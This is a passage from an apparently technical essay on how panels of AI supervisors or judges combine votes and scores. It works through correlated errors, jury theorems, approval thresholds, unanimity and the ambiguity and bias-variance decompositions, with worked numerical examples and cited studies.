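A very large panel is nearly always right when the leader is. When the leader is wrong, the panel can still outvote it if (1−π)p exceeds 1/2. With p = 0.7, this requires π below 0.286. The majority's accuracy tends to 1 below that threshold and to 0.7 above it, because above it the majority repeats the leader. The effective number of votes changes smoothly across the threshold, so it does not show this drop. Between π = 0.28 and π = 0.30, its ceiling falls only from 12.8 to 11.1, while the limiting accuracy falls from 100% to 70%.

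At π = 0.30, majority accuracy is 77% with three supervisors and 84% with 21. It eventually falls, but slowly, and with 1,001 supervisors it is still 78%, well above its limit. Adding supervisors helps at first because their own errors cancel out, but later hurts because the leader's errors become decisive.

Vanishing covariance is sufficient but not necessary for the majority's accuracy to tend to 1. In the model, at π = 0.2, which is below the threshold, the correlation stays at 0.04 however many supervisors are added, yet accuracy still tends to 1.

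Karge and colleagues allow supervisors to differ in competence, choose among more than two options and vote for several at once. Let Δ be the supervisors' average probability of choosing the correct option minus their average probability of choosing the most likely wrong one, before the leader influences them. Large panels choose the correct option if π is below Δ/(1+Δ), regardless of the leader's competence. Karge and colleagues also give a panel size that guarantees a chosen accuracy. For two labels, Δ = 0.4 and a target of 95%, the guarantee requires 89 supervisors at π = 0.1 and 417 at π = 0.2. Smaller panels may also reach the target, since the bound covers the worst case.

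Boland and colleagues also compared direct majorities with indirect ones, in which groups vote first and the majority of groups decides. According to Pivato, Owen argued in 1986 that an indirect vote can be more reliable when correlation is concentrated within groups. Suppose a panel has three copies of one supervisor and two independent supervisors, each correct 70% of the time. In a direct vote the copies always form the majority, so the panel's accuracy is also 70%. If the copies are grouped into one vote, the panel has three independent votes and its accuracy rises to 78.4%. A developer could apply this to a panel in which one language model votes several times with different prompts, although such votes are rarely exact copies.

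### Pairwise correlation alone

Another way to complete the model is to assume that nothing beyond pairwise correlation exists. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026), in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, build on a model of exchangeable voters in which every pair has correlation ρ and all higher-order correlations are zero. If Pₙ is the accuracy of an independent majority, the correlated majority's accuracy is

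Pₙ − ½(n−1)ρ(p − ½) × dPₙ/dp.

The derivative is positive, so a positive correlation lowers the majority's accuracy when supervisors are competent. For three competent supervisors, the majority's advantage over one supervisor simplifies to p(1−p)(2p−1)(1−3ρ), so voting helps if ρ is below 1/3 and hurts if it is above, regardless of p.

A larger panel can be less accurate than a smaller one. With p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.3, a majority vote of three supervisors is right 70.8% of the time. A majority vote of five is right 67.8% of the time, which is worse than a single supervisor's 70%, even though the effective number of votes rises from 1.9 to 2.3.

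The model can't represent strong correlation, because some voting patterns would have negative probability if ρ exceeded a limit that is at most 2/(n−1). For nine supervisors, ρ can therefore be no higher than 0.25, which implies at least three effective votes, but Kohli's nine language-model judges had about two. The limit comes from setting the higher-order correlations to zero. Kaniovski and Zaigraev attribute it mainly to exchangeability, but identical copies are exchangeable and have a correlation of 1. The model suits small panels with mild dependence, but it can't describe a large panel if the correlation doesn't fall as members are added.

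Within this model, a voting quota can cancel the effect of correlation, a result Pivato credits to Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2011). If a correct verdict needs at least k right votes, positive correlation lowers the chance of a correct verdict when k is below 1 + (n−1)p, raises it when k is above, and has no effect when the two are equal. For five supervisors with p = 0.75, the neutral quota is k = 4. At least four of them are right 63.3% of the time at every correlation the model permits. A simple majority is right 89.6% of the time under independence and 73.8% at ρ = 0.3. The neutral quota makes performance predictable, but the simple majority is still much more accurate in this case.

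### Different correlation on true and false cases

A majority vote treats the two possible errors alike. Many supervisors instead approve or reject something, such as a proof or a piece of code, and approving a bad item may be much worse than rejecting a good one. The developer can then choose a threshold k and accept an item if at least k of n supervisors approve it. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, study this choice when supervisors' errors have one correlation on good items and another on bad ones. They minimise

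P(reject | good) + κ × P(accept | bad),

where κ is the ratio of bad to good items multiplied by the relative cost of accepting a bad one.

Raising the threshold from k to k+1 changes the decision only for items with exactly k approvals. The change reduces expected loss if κ times the probability of k approvals on a bad item exceeds the probability of k approvals on a good one. Correlation affects the choice of threshold by changing both probabilities. If accepting bad items becomes more harmful, the best threshold never falls, however the supervisors' errors depend on one another.

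Suppose three supervisors each approve 80% of good items and 30% of bad ones. The table compares requiring a majority to approve an item with requiring all three to. In the second row, all three approve 18% of bad items and exactly two approve 9%, compared with 2.7% and 18.9% if they voted independently. In the fourth row, all three approve 68% of good items and exactly two approve 10%, compared with 51.2% and 38.4% if they voted independently.

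| Where votes are correlated | κ | Loss if two approvals suffice | Loss if all three must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3 | 0.752 | **0.569** |
| Bad items | 3 | **0.914** | 1.028 |
| Nowhere | 1 | **0.320** | 0.515 |
| Good items | 1 | 0.436 | **0.347** |

When votes are correlated on bad items, requiring unanimity blocks few of the bad items that a majority would approve, because the third supervisor often approves them too. Unanimity still rejects many good items, so majority vote becomes the better rule. When votes are correlated on good items, unanimous approval is common and a 2–1 approval is rare. A 2–1 approval then more often indicates a bad item, so requiring unanimity is better. The individual approval rates are the same in all four rows.

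If errors are more correlated on bad items than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence that an item is good than a divided vote. For example, nine supervisors might each approve a good item independently with probability 0.75. Nine-tenths of bad items are ordinary, and each supervisor approves them with probability 0.2. The remaining tenth are deceptive, and each supervisor approves them with probability 0.95. The supervisors' error correlation is therefore 0 on good items and 0.25 on bad ones.

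| Approvals | Probability if good | Probability if bad | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 9 | 23.4% | 0.3% | 72 |
| 7 of 9 | 30.0% | 0.7% | 46 |
| 8 of 9 | 22.5% | 3.0% | 7.5 |
| 9 of 9 | 7.5% | 6.3% | 1.2 |

Unanimous approval is only weak evidence that an item is good, because deceptive items typically receive it. A developer who assumed independence on bad items would put the last ratio above 8,000. If good and bad items are equally common and a wrong acceptance is twice as bad as a wrong rejection, the best rule accepts items with five to eight approvals and rejects those with nine, which no simple threshold can do. Li and Hai derive the same reversal in a model where each supervisor's verdict depends on two normally distributed random factors, one shared and one private.

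Li and Hai then tested threshold choice on 174,384 votes from 28 language models. The models judged worked solutions to maths problems, short programs, answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, and factual claims, which they checked against evidence. Li and Hai estimated approval rates and correlations on half of the items and measured losses on the other half, with κ ranging from 0.25 to 4. Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 (losses are multiplied by 100). Choosing the threshold from approval rates and costs, while assuming independence, reduced the loss to 52.50. Including the correlations reduced it to 50.77.

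More than four-fifths of the improvement came from taking costs and approval rates into account, which requires no knowledge of correlation. The further gain from modelling correlation was 1.73 (95% interval 0.68 to 2.33), so it is probably real for these models and tasks, but small. The two methods chose different thresholds in 41% of cases, so the small gain suggests that neighbouring thresholds often had similar losses. The correlation estimates were also rough, since more than three-quarters of the fitted correlation matrices needed adjustment before they described a possible set of votes.

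Among openly available models from different families, the average correlation between the underlying scores was 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. The gap between good and bad items was larger for individual pairs of models, but the averages are so close that there is little reason to expect that unanimous approval is usually a warning sign.

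## Shared causes of error and the limit on large panels

Supervisors that never see one another's labels can still make correlated mistakes, because the same things influence all of them. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, blame Condorcet's independence premise for the misleading conclusion that large crowds are infallible. Their example is a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is imminent, prevents them from communicating, and adopts the majority view. Most reasonable economists will be wrong together if published figures make the banks look healthier than they are, or if the economists all interpret the figures using the same faulty theory. Even the weather can make their votes correlated, if it gives them headaches that worsen their forecasts.

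A common cause of votes is anything that affects more than one of them, such as an item's difficulty or, for AI supervisors, the instructions in a shared prompt. The resulting correlation is usually positive, because one supervisor's error is evidence that the item is misleading or the prompt is bad, which makes the others more likely to be wrong too. According to the common cause principle, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach published in 1956, two correlated things that don't affect each other have common causes, and the correlation disappears once you hold all those causes fixed.

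### A panel with some misleading items

Suppose every supervisor on a panel has a competence of 0.9 on 80% of items and 0.3 on the other 20%. The items in the second group are misleading, meaning that supervisors are more likely to choose the wrong label than the right one. The supervisors' errors on any given item are independent, so Condorcet's formula applies to each kind of item separately, and the panel's overall accuracy is the weighted average of the two results.

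| Supervisors | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward items (80%) | 0.900 | 0.972 | 0.991 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 1 |
| Misleading items (20%) | 0.300 | 0.216 | 0.163 | 0.126 | 0.099 | 0 |
| **All items** | **0.780** | **0.821** | **0.826** | **0.823** | **0.819** | **0.800** |
| All items, if errors were independent | 0.780 | 0.876 | 0.926 | 0.954 | 0.971 | 1 |

Accuracy peaks at five supervisors and then falls towards 0.80. A panel of five already gets nearly all the straightforward items right, so adding supervisors helps little on those items, but it makes the panel less likely to get misleading items right by luck. The fall is small, and matters less than the limit on accuracy: even an unlimited panel is only slightly better than one supervisor. In the last row, each supervisor is also right 78% of the time, but a different, randomly chosen fifth of the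 items misleads each one. A panel of nine such supervisors is right 97% of the time.

The mixture of items is enough to make the errors correlated. When errors are independent on each item, the covariance between two supervisors' errors equals the variance of their competence across items. The error correlation is therefore

ρ = (variance of competence) / (p(1−p)),

where p is the average competence. The variance here is 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.3)² = 0.0576, so ρ is 0.0576 / (0.78 × 0.22), or about 0.34. At that correlation, no panel has more than about three effective votes.

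However, the correlation does not determine the ceiling. Suppose supervisors are always right on 54% of items and right 52% of the time on the rest. A single supervisor's accuracy is again 0.78, and the error correlation is 0.33, almost the same as before. But competence is now above 1/2 on every item, so the majority's accuracy tends to 1 as the panel grows, though very slowly. It is only 0.79 with nine supervisors and 0.95 with 1,001. The accuracy of a very large panel is limited by the share of items on which most supervisors would be wrong, and that share can't be calculated from the average accuracy and the correlation.

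### Independence or competence

Condorcet's theorem requires voters to be both independent and competent. In *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, Dietrich (2008) shows the flaw in an argument that a court meets both conditions. The argument supports competence by noting that, although a judge may well be wrong when the evidence is misleading, such cases are exceptions, so the judge is right more than half the time across many cases. It supports independence by noting that, although judges who have seen the same evidence tend to vote alike, nothing connects their votes once you fix the evidence and everything else they share.

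Each half of the argument is reasonable, but Dietrich writes that "one cannot have it both ways" because the two halves concern different probabilities. The argument for competence is about a case picked at random from a large class, while the argument for independence is about one particular case with its own evidence and circumstances.

Votes on a fixed case are still partly random. Dietrich separates common causes from private ones, which affect only one voter, such as whether a judge slept well or was listening when a witness spoke. Private causes vary independently from judge to judge, so the votes are plausibly independent once the common causes are fixed. When a developer samples several answers from one language model, the random choice of words acts as a private cause.

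But competence then has to hold for the case at hand. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe an innocent defendant who happens to look exactly like the murderer on a security camera's recording. Jurors in that case will mostly be wrong, and those who get it right may do so because they weren't paying attention to the recording. The dilemma depends on how much one holds fixed:

| Held fixed | Are errors independent? | Is competence above 1/2? |
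|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Implausible, because votes have common causes | Plausible |
| The correct answer | Still implausible, for the same reason | Plausible |
| The correct answer and all common causes | Plausible | Implausible, because some cases are misleading |

The two premises are logically compatible, since a set with no misleading items would satisfy both. Dietrich and Spiekermann claim that realistic problems almost never do. The example above shows the same conflict. If you pick an item at random, competence is 0.78 but errors have a correlation of 0.34. If you fix the kind of item, the correlation vanishes but competence is 0.3 on a fifth of the items.

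A developer can't escape the dilemma by checking competence on each new item. As Dietrich points out, an observer can often see that the evidence strongly suggests one answer, and so can predict that nearly everyone will choose it. Competence on that item is then close to 1 or close to 0, but the observer needs the correct answer to tell which. Checking the competence premise for an item may therefore be harder than labelling it. A sample of correctly labelled items can still show roughly how many items are misleading, but not which of the unlabelled ones are.

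### Two theorems that hold common causes fixed

Dietrich and Spiekermann present two jury theorems whose premises are conditional on some fixed set of facts. These facts might be just the correct answer or might include every common cause of the votes.

The Conditional Jury Theorem has two premises:

1. Given the facts, whatever they are, the supervisors' errors are independent.
2. Given the facts, whatever they are, each supervisor's competence exceeds 1/2 and is the same for all supervisors.

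Both of Condorcet's conclusions then follow. The proof applies Condorcet's theorem to each possible set of facts and averages the results. Competence can vary from one set of facts to another, but it must always exceed 1/2, so even one rare class of misleading items violates the second premise.

The Competence-Sensitive Jury Theorem keeps the independence premise and replaces the other with a weaker one, called tendency to competence. For every positive amount ε, competence must equal 1/2 + ε at least as often as it equals 1/2 − ε. For instance, a competence of 0.7 must be at least as common as a competence of 0.3. Supervisors must still be equally competent on any given item. Accuracy then rises with panel size as before, but its limit is

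P(the facts favour the truth) + ½ × P(the facts are neutral).

A very large panel is nearly always right on items where the facts favour the truth (competence above 1/2), nearly always wrong on misleading items (competence below 1/2), and right half the time on neutral items, where competence is exactly 1/2 and members are guessing. The limit follows from these rates and the share of each kind of item. In the example, it is 0.80, and it would be 0.85 if half of the misleading items were neutral instead.

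Accuracy rises at every step because gains on some items at least offset losses on others. As in Condorcet's theorem, adding two supervisors to a panel of n changes accuracy on items with competence p by C(n, m)(p(1−p))ᵐ(2p − 1), where m = (n+1)/2. This gives a gain at p = 0.7 and an equally large loss at p = 0.3, so the gains at least offset the losses if items with competence 0.7 are at least as common as items with competence 0.3. The same holds for every other pair p and 1 − p.

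The example violates tendency to competence, because 20% of items have a competence of 0.3 and none have 0.7. The gains come from items with a competence of 0.9, where p(1−p) is 0.09, and the losses from items where it is 0.21. The overall change is

C(n, m) × (0.64 × 0.09ᵐ − 0.08 × 0.21ᵐ).

Gains start out larger but shrink faster. The change is positive when the panel grows from one to three and from three to five, and negative for each later increase.

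Less competent supervisors can satisfy the premise. If competence on the straightforward items were 0.7 instead of 0.9, accuracy would rise steadily from 0.62 with one supervisor to 0.74 with nine, and would approach the same limit of 0.80 as the original panel. The original panel is still more accurate at every size, although its accuracy falls after five members.

Tendency to competence is sufficient for steady improvement but not necessary. If competence on the misleading items were 0.05 instead of 0.3, tendency to competence would still fail, since no items have a competence of 0.95. But accuracy would rise from 0.73 with one supervisor to 0.80 in the limit. A single supervisor already gets nearly all of these misleading items wrong, so a larger panel can lower accuracy on them only slightly. In a very large panel, the effect of adding supervisors depends on the items with competence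 closest to 1/2, because votes on those items are the slowest to settle.

### A panel cannot beat its shared evidence

Dietrich and List reached a similar limit in 2004 by considering how the truth influences the votes. They argue that Condorcet's independence premise requires the state of the world, such as the defendant's guilt, to be the latest common cause of the votes, meaning that once the truth is fixed, nothing else the jurors share may affect how they vote. Jurors who may use only the evidence presented in court don't meet this condition, because the truth influences their votes through that shared evidence. If the evidence is misleading, it affects every juror's vote.

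As a jury with shared evidence grows, its majority converges on the verdict that an ideal reader of that evidence would reach, which is correct only if the evidence isn't misleading. For example, the evidence might support the correct label on 80% of items, with each supervisor independently interpreting it properly 90% of the time. One supervisor is then right on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of items, since misreading misleading evidence gives the correct label. A majority of nine supervisors is right on just under 80%, and no panel can exceed 80%. With better supervisors, a smaller panel can get close to this limit, but it can't exceed it, because even a perfect reader of the evidence would be right on only 80% of items.

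In the earlier example, a panel of five reaches 82.6% because its supervisors are right on 30% of the misleading items instead of 10%. They get some of these items right for reasons unrelated to the shared evidence, or because their errors there are less consistent. This advantage gradually disappears as the panel grows.

The shared evidence may also fail to settle the question. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this possible underdetermination, as when everything available to a jury leaves both guilt and innocence possible. They treat mathematics as an exception, because logical facts determine whether a conjecture is true. But a majority of mathematicians can still be wrong if the conjecture is misleading to most of them.

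### Repeated votes from one language model

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, gave early evidence of this pattern in language models. They collected 400 GPT-3.5 answers to each question in four multiple-choice datasets: high-school physics, expert-written science questions, questions that invite common misconceptions, and claims to check. They drew random samples of these answers to simulate votes of different sizes. Accuracy rose at first and then fell as they added votes.

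Chen and colleagues explain the fall by separating easy questions from difficult ones, for which some wrong answer is more likely than the correct one. Adding votes raised accuracy on the easy questions and lowered it on the difficult ones. They classed 53% of the questions in the physics dataset as easy and 47% as difficult. An unlimited vote would, by definition, get only the easy questions right, so its accuracy would be about 53%.

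Chen and colleagues also derived the best number of votes for two-label questions of two kinds. Let α be the share of easy questions, p₁ the competence on them, and p₂ the competence on difficult ones. Up to rounding, the best number is

2 × log[ α(2p₁−1) / ((1−α)(1−2p₂)) ] / log[ p₂(1−p₂) / (p₁(1−p₁)) ].

For the running example, the formula gives 2 × log 8 / log 2.33 = 4.9, which agrees with the peak at five. If 95% of items were easy, the best number of votes would be nine. The formula applies only when accuracy rises and then falls as votes are added. For that to happen, p₁ + p₂ must be above 1, so that competence is closer to 0.5 on difficult items than on easy ones, and there must be enough easy items for three votes to be more accurate than one. With competences of 0.9 on easy items and 0.3 on difficult ones, at least 54% of items must be easy; below that share, every added pair of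 votes lowers accuracy.

In simulations of 15 such mixtures, the formula gave the best number of votes every time, using competences estimated from 100 items. This tests the mathematics more than it tests language models, because the simulated data had exactly the two difficulty levels that the formula assumes. For the real questions, which had more than two options and many levels of difficulty, Chen and colleagues fitted an approximate curve instead.

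The experiment sampled one model repeatedly, so the model's entire training is a common cause of the votes. In a panel of different models, a mistake peculiar to one model affects only that model's vote, and the ceiling rises to the share of items that most of the models get right. The physics figures are specific to GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, but the decline on difficult questions is not specific to that model.

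A developer might be able to use fewer votes on difficult questions if a model could identify them. Chen and colleagues asked models to predict which questions were difficult. GPT-3.5 was about as accurate as always guessing the more common class, and GPT-4 improved on that guess by 3% to 11%. Newer models may do better. But a model that could reliably recognise when the most popular answer was wrong would be useful for far more than choosing the number of votes.

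### Unanimity when a common failure is possible

Sasahara and colleagues point out that a panel whose members are all wrong looks the same as one whose members are all right. If errors were independent and the two labels equally likely beforehand, the odds that a unanimous label from nine supervisors, each with a competence of 0.78, is correct would be (0.78/0.22)⁹, or nearly 90,000 to 1.

In the running example, all nine supervisors are right on about 0.8 × 0.9⁹ = 31.0% of items and all nine are wrong on about 0.2 × 0.7⁹ = 0.8%, so the odds that a unanimous verdict is correct are only 38 to 1. Unanimity is still good evidence in this case, but a developer who assumed independence would overstate the odds by a factor of more than 2,000.

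These odds continue to improve as the panel grows, because supervisors agree more often on straightforward items than on misleading ones. The odds worsen if supervisors agree more often on the misleading items. Suppose supervisors are wrong on misleading items 95% of the time instead of 70%. The odds that a unanimous label is correct then fall from 3.4 to 1 with three supervisors to 2.5 to 1 with nine and 1.3 to 1 with 21. In a large panel, at least one supervisor will usually get a straightforward item wrong, so a growing share of the unanimous votes comes from misleading items. The majority's overall accuracy still rises as the panel grows, even though its unanimous votes become less reliable.

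Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, studied this effect with a hidden failure state, a rare condition that makes a positive result very likely whatever the truth is. In their example, archaeologists want to know whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy, which are equally likely. A laboratory test for British clay is wrong 30% of the time. But 1% of pots, half of them British, contain an additive that makes the test positive 90% of the time wherever the pot was made. After n positive tests, the odds that the pot is British are

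(0.99 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.01 × 0.9ⁿ) / (0.99 × 0.3ⁿ + 0.01 × 0.9ⁿ).

The probability of a British origin is 95% after five positive tests, but falls to 90% after ten and 62% after 20. With no additive, the probability after ten would be more than 99.9%. The 0.9ⁿ terms are negligible at first, but they shrink more slowly than the others and eventually dominate. The positive results are then mainly evidence that the pot contains the additive, and the probability of a British origin returns to about 50%.

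Gunn and colleagues applied the same calculation to police line-ups, using error rates from an experiment with eyewitnesses. If the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, and 1% of line-ups are biased so that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect regardless of guilt, the probability of guilt stays below 95% however many witnesses unanimously pick the suspect. They also discuss a rule of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judea, that a defendant was acquitted if all the judges found him guilty. Their model gives a statistical reason for the rule, but it assumes how often trials are biased and how judges vote in biased trials.

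A possible common failure also limits repeated testing, even when the individual tests are excellent. A standard test for prime numbers wrongly passes a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so 64 independent repetitions should reduce the error rate to at most 2⁻¹²⁸. Gunn and colleagues estimated that, over a month, a memory error has a probability of about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ of altering the program so that it passes every composite number. More repetitions on that computer cannot bring the error rate below this figure, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times the intended rate.

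A developer need not discard unanimous labels. Their reliability depends on how common the misleading items are and how consistently supervisors fail on them. The developer can estimate it by carefully checking the labels on a random sample of unanimous items. Checking only the items on which supervisors disagree would miss the unanimous errors.

### Separate evidence for each supervisor

One reply to the ceiling is to give each supervisor its own evidence. Several doctors might run separate tests on a patient, or several chemists might each perform an experiment on the same liquid. A new member then contributes new information and not merely another interpretation of the old. AI supervisors could do something similar by searching for different documents or running different tests on a piece of code. Dietrich and Spiekermann accept that this may be the one setting in which a large group could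 become infallible, but the conditions are demanding:

1. It must be possible to produce new evidence indefinitely. Further experiments may be available to the chemists, but a court has a limited record of past events.
2. Each supervisor's evidence must favour the correct answer with the same probability above 1/2, whichever answer is correct.
3. Once the correct answer is fixed, the pieces of evidence must be independent. If something about the patient's body makes every virus test unreliable, more doctors won't help.
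4. Each supervisor must base its label on its own evidence alone.

The third condition is the hardest to verify, because separate tests can share an unnoticed flaw. Two AI supervisors that search the web separately may find pages that repeat the same error, and two that write their own tests for a program may misunderstand the specification in the same way.

Partial success still helps considerably. Suppose separate evidence makes half of the shared failures in the running example independent across supervisors, so that misleading items fall from 20% to 10%. If each supervisor's overall accuracy stays at 78%, competence on the remaining 90% of items must be 0.83. A panel of nine is then right 90% of the time instead of 82%, and the ceiling for large panels rises from 0.80 to 0.90.

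Letting supervisors exchange evidence before they vote can also raise the ceiling. The exchange makes their errors more correlated, which conflicts with Condorcet's original independence premise. It is compatible with the Competence-Sensitive theorem, which requires independence only after the shared evidence is fixed. If the pooled evidence makes a misleading item straightforward, the majority becomes more likely to label it correctly. But the exchange can also make a straightforward item misleading, if one supervisor's misleading evidence persuades others that would have been right without it.

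## Averaged scores and the ambiguity decomposition

When supervisors return scores, a developer can average them instead of taking a vote. An exact identity then relates the squared error of the average score to the errors of the individual supervisors, and it holds however strongly those errors are correlated.

Suppose n supervisors rate an answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Let t be the true value, fᵢ the score from supervisor i, and f̄ the mean score. The ambiguity is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1995), showed that

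(f̄ − t)² = (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − t)² − (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − f̄)².

The squared error of the mean equals the average member's squared error minus the ambiguity.

### Proof and example

To prove the identity, split each supervisor's error into its distance from the mean and the mean's distance from the truth:

fᵢ − t = (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − t).

Squaring both sides gives

(fᵢ − t)² = (fᵢ − f̄)² + 2(fᵢ − f̄)(f̄ − t) + (f̄ − t)².

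Now average over the supervisors. In the middle term, f̄ − t is the same for everyone, and the distances fᵢ − f̄ average to zero because f̄ is the mean of the scores. The middle term therefore vanishes, leaving

(1/n) Σ (fᵢ − t)² = (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − f̄)² + (f̄ − t)².

Moving the ambiguity to the other side of the equation completes the proof. The proof also works for a weighted mean if the weights sum to one and both averages use the same weights.

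Suppose the true value is 0.8 and three supervisors give scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5.

| | Score | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor A | 0.9 | 0.0100 | 0.0544 |
| Supervisor B | 0.6 | 0.0400 | 0.0044 |
| Supervisor C | 0.5 | 0.0900 | 0.0278 |
| Average | 0.667 | 0.0467 | 0.0289 |

The squared error of the mean score is 0.0467 − 0.0289 = 0.0178. This is well below the average member's error, but above supervisor A's error of 0.0100. Because the ambiguity can't be negative, the mean score's error is never greater than the average member's, though it can be greater than the best member's.

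Even the comparison with the average member is weaker than it sounds, because one bad score can dominate an average of squared errors. Suppose four supervisors give the correct score of 0.8 and another gives 0.3, so the mean is 0.7. The mean's squared error is 0.01, while the supervisors' average squared error is 0.05, yet four of the five supervisors are more accurate than the mean.

In *Wisdom of crowds*, Reia and Fontanari (2020) compared the mean forecast with individual forecasts in a long-running survey of professional economists who predict American economic indicators. The mean beat most of the forecasters in 66.8% of 8,650 sets of forecasts and all of them in 1.7%. In one survey, 85% of the 39 forecasters beat the mean because four extreme forecasts had distorted it. Reia and Fontanari then replaced the economists with simulated forecasters that had the same spread but independent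 errors centred on the truth. Their mean beat most of them 99.8% of the time and all of them 16.3% of the time. The ambiguity decomposition holds for both groups, so the difference comes from the economists' shared errors.

### The diversity prediction theorem

The same identity appears in social science as Scott Page's diversity prediction theorem, which states that crowd error equals average error minus diversity, where diversity is the same quantity as the ambiguity. Page illustrates the theorem in *Leveraging Diversity* with guesses of an ox's weight from a contest that Francis Galton reported in 1907. The squared error of the mean guess was 0.6, the average squared error was 2,956.0, and the diversity was 2,955.4. If the units are squared pounds, a typical guess missed by about 54 pounds and the mean by less than one.

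Other crowds have done much worse. In *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, Nobre and Fontanari (2020) asked more than a hundred students to estimate each of three quantities. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the squared error of the mean estimate as a share of the students' average squared error.

| Task | True value | Mean guess | Share of squared error that remained |
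|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a paper strip | 22.4 cm | 22.0 cm | 1% |
| Sweets in a jar | 636 | 531 | 18% |
| Pages in a book | 784 | 561 | 55% |

The identity is true in every row, so it can't explain why averaging removed nearly all of the error in one task and less than half in another. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, a LessWrong post, gives an absurd example: the identity would still hold if you weighed a group of experts and treated their weights in pounds as forecasts of the price of oil. The guarantee also depends on squaring the errors. If the penalty is the square root of the error and everyone is wrong in the same direction, a randomly chosen member does better on average than the mean.

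### What disagreement reveals without correct answers

The ambiguity depends only on the scores, so a developer can calculate it on unlabelled items. It equals the amount by which the mean's error is lower than the average member's, but it does not show how large either error is. An error that every supervisor shares leaves the ambiguity unchanged. If the three supervisors in the first example had each given a score 0.2 lower, the ambiguity would still be 0.0289, but the average member's error would be 0.14 and the mean's error would be 0.1111, about six times its earlier value.

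Large disagreement is more informative than small disagreement. The squared error of the mean can't be negative, so the members' average squared error on an item must be at least as large as the ambiguity. If supervisors' scores are far apart, at least some of them must be far from the truth. Krogh and Vedelsby used ambiguity to choose which training examples to label. They trained five small neural networks to reproduce a simple mathematical function, each time adding the example with the largest ambiguity among 800 random candidates. These ensembles made smaller errors than ensembles trained on randomly chosen examples. The method assumes that disagreement roughly tracks error, which was true for this function.

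### Bias, variance and covariance

The identity describes one set of scores. To predict what more supervisors would do, one has to ask how the scores might have come out differently. Imagine training every supervisor many times, each time with a fresh sample of training data and new random starting weights, and asking it to score the same item. Writing E for the average over these repetitions, define:

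- the bias of supervisor i, E(fᵢ) − t, which is how far its typical score lies from the truth
- its variance, E[(fᵢ − E(fᵢ))²], which measures how much its score changes from one training run to another
- the covariance of supervisors i and j, E[(fᵢ − E(fᵢ))(fⱼ − E(fⱼ))], which is positive if their scores tend to be unusually high or low in the same repetitions.

The mean score is itself an estimate of t, so its expected squared error is its squared bias plus its variance:

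E[(f̄ − t)²] = (E(f̄) − t)² + E[(f̄ − E(f̄))²].

The bias of the mean is the average of the supervisors' biases. Its variance is the sum of n variances and n(n−1) covariances, divided by n², as for the share of right votes. The expected squared error of the mean is therefore

(average bias)² + (average variance)/n + (1 − 1/n) × (average covariance).

Ueda and Nakano derived this decomposition for machine learning in *Generalization error of ensemble estimators* (1996), with a further constant term for noise in the true values. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo point out in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles* (2005) that Harry Markowitz had published an equivalent result in his 1952 work on investment portfolios.

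Suppose scores run from 0 to 100. Each supervisor has a bias of 5 points and a standard deviation of 10, and the correlation between any two of them across training runs is 0.3. The squared bias is then 25, the variance 100 and the covariance 30.

| Supervisors | 1 | 3 | 9 | 21 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared average bias | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Variance term | 100 | 33.3 | 11.1 | 4.8 | 0 |
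| Covariance term | 0 | 20 | 26.7 | 28.6 | 30 |
| **Expected squared error** | **125** | **78.3** | **62.8** | **58.3** | **55** |

As the panel grows, only the variance term shrinks towards zero. The covariance term grows towards the full average covariance, and the bias term stays the same as long as new members have the same bias as the old ones. Three supervisors achieve two-thirds of the reduction in error that an unlimited panel would. *Bias, Variance and the Combination of Least Squares Estimators* describes the extreme case in which every member learns from an independent data set. The covariance would then disappear, but the bias would remain.

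Nobre and Fontanari's jar of sweets shows the effect of a shared bias. They repeatedly drew random groups from the 105 guesses and recorded how often the group's mean came within 5% of the true number. This happened most often, in 14% of draws, for groups of five. Groups of 20 or more did worse than a single guess, and the chance fell towards zero as groups grew larger. The students tended to guess too low, so the means of larger groups clustered more closely around a number that was too low. Larger groups still had lower squared error on average, because their means varied less. A developer who needs scores within a fixed tolerance may therefore prefer a different panel size from one who wants the lowest squared error.

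Biases with opposite signs can cancel, because the decomposition contains the square of the average bias, not the average of the squared biases. If one supervisor typically scores 10 points too high and another 10 points too low, each has a squared bias of 100, but their mean score has no bias. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) uses the term disparity for the average squared bias minus the square of the average bias. Disparity is zero for repeated training runs of one design, because they all have the same expected score. It can be positive for models of different designs, which is a reason to combine different kinds of model instead of several copies of one.

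Large panels can also tolerate members that would be poor choices on their own. Sollich and Krogh, in *Learning with ensembles*, found that large ensembles of simple linear models do best when the members overfit, meaning they follow their own training data too closely. Overfitting usually lowers a model's bias and raises its variance. Averaging removes much of the extra variance if the members don't share it, and the ensemble keeps the lower bias.

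### Shared mistakes and the covariance term

The covariance term contains only errors that vary together from one training run to the next, so it excludes some of the mistakes the supervisors share. If a misconception is common on the web, every model trained on web text may repeat it, and retraining the models on a fresh sample of the web would produce the same error. That error belongs to the bias term and can be present even if the covariance is zero.

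Developers who use existing language models usually have one version of each, so they can't estimate these terms separately. They can still measure the combined effect on items with known true values. The error of the mean is the average of the members' errors, and squaring that average gives

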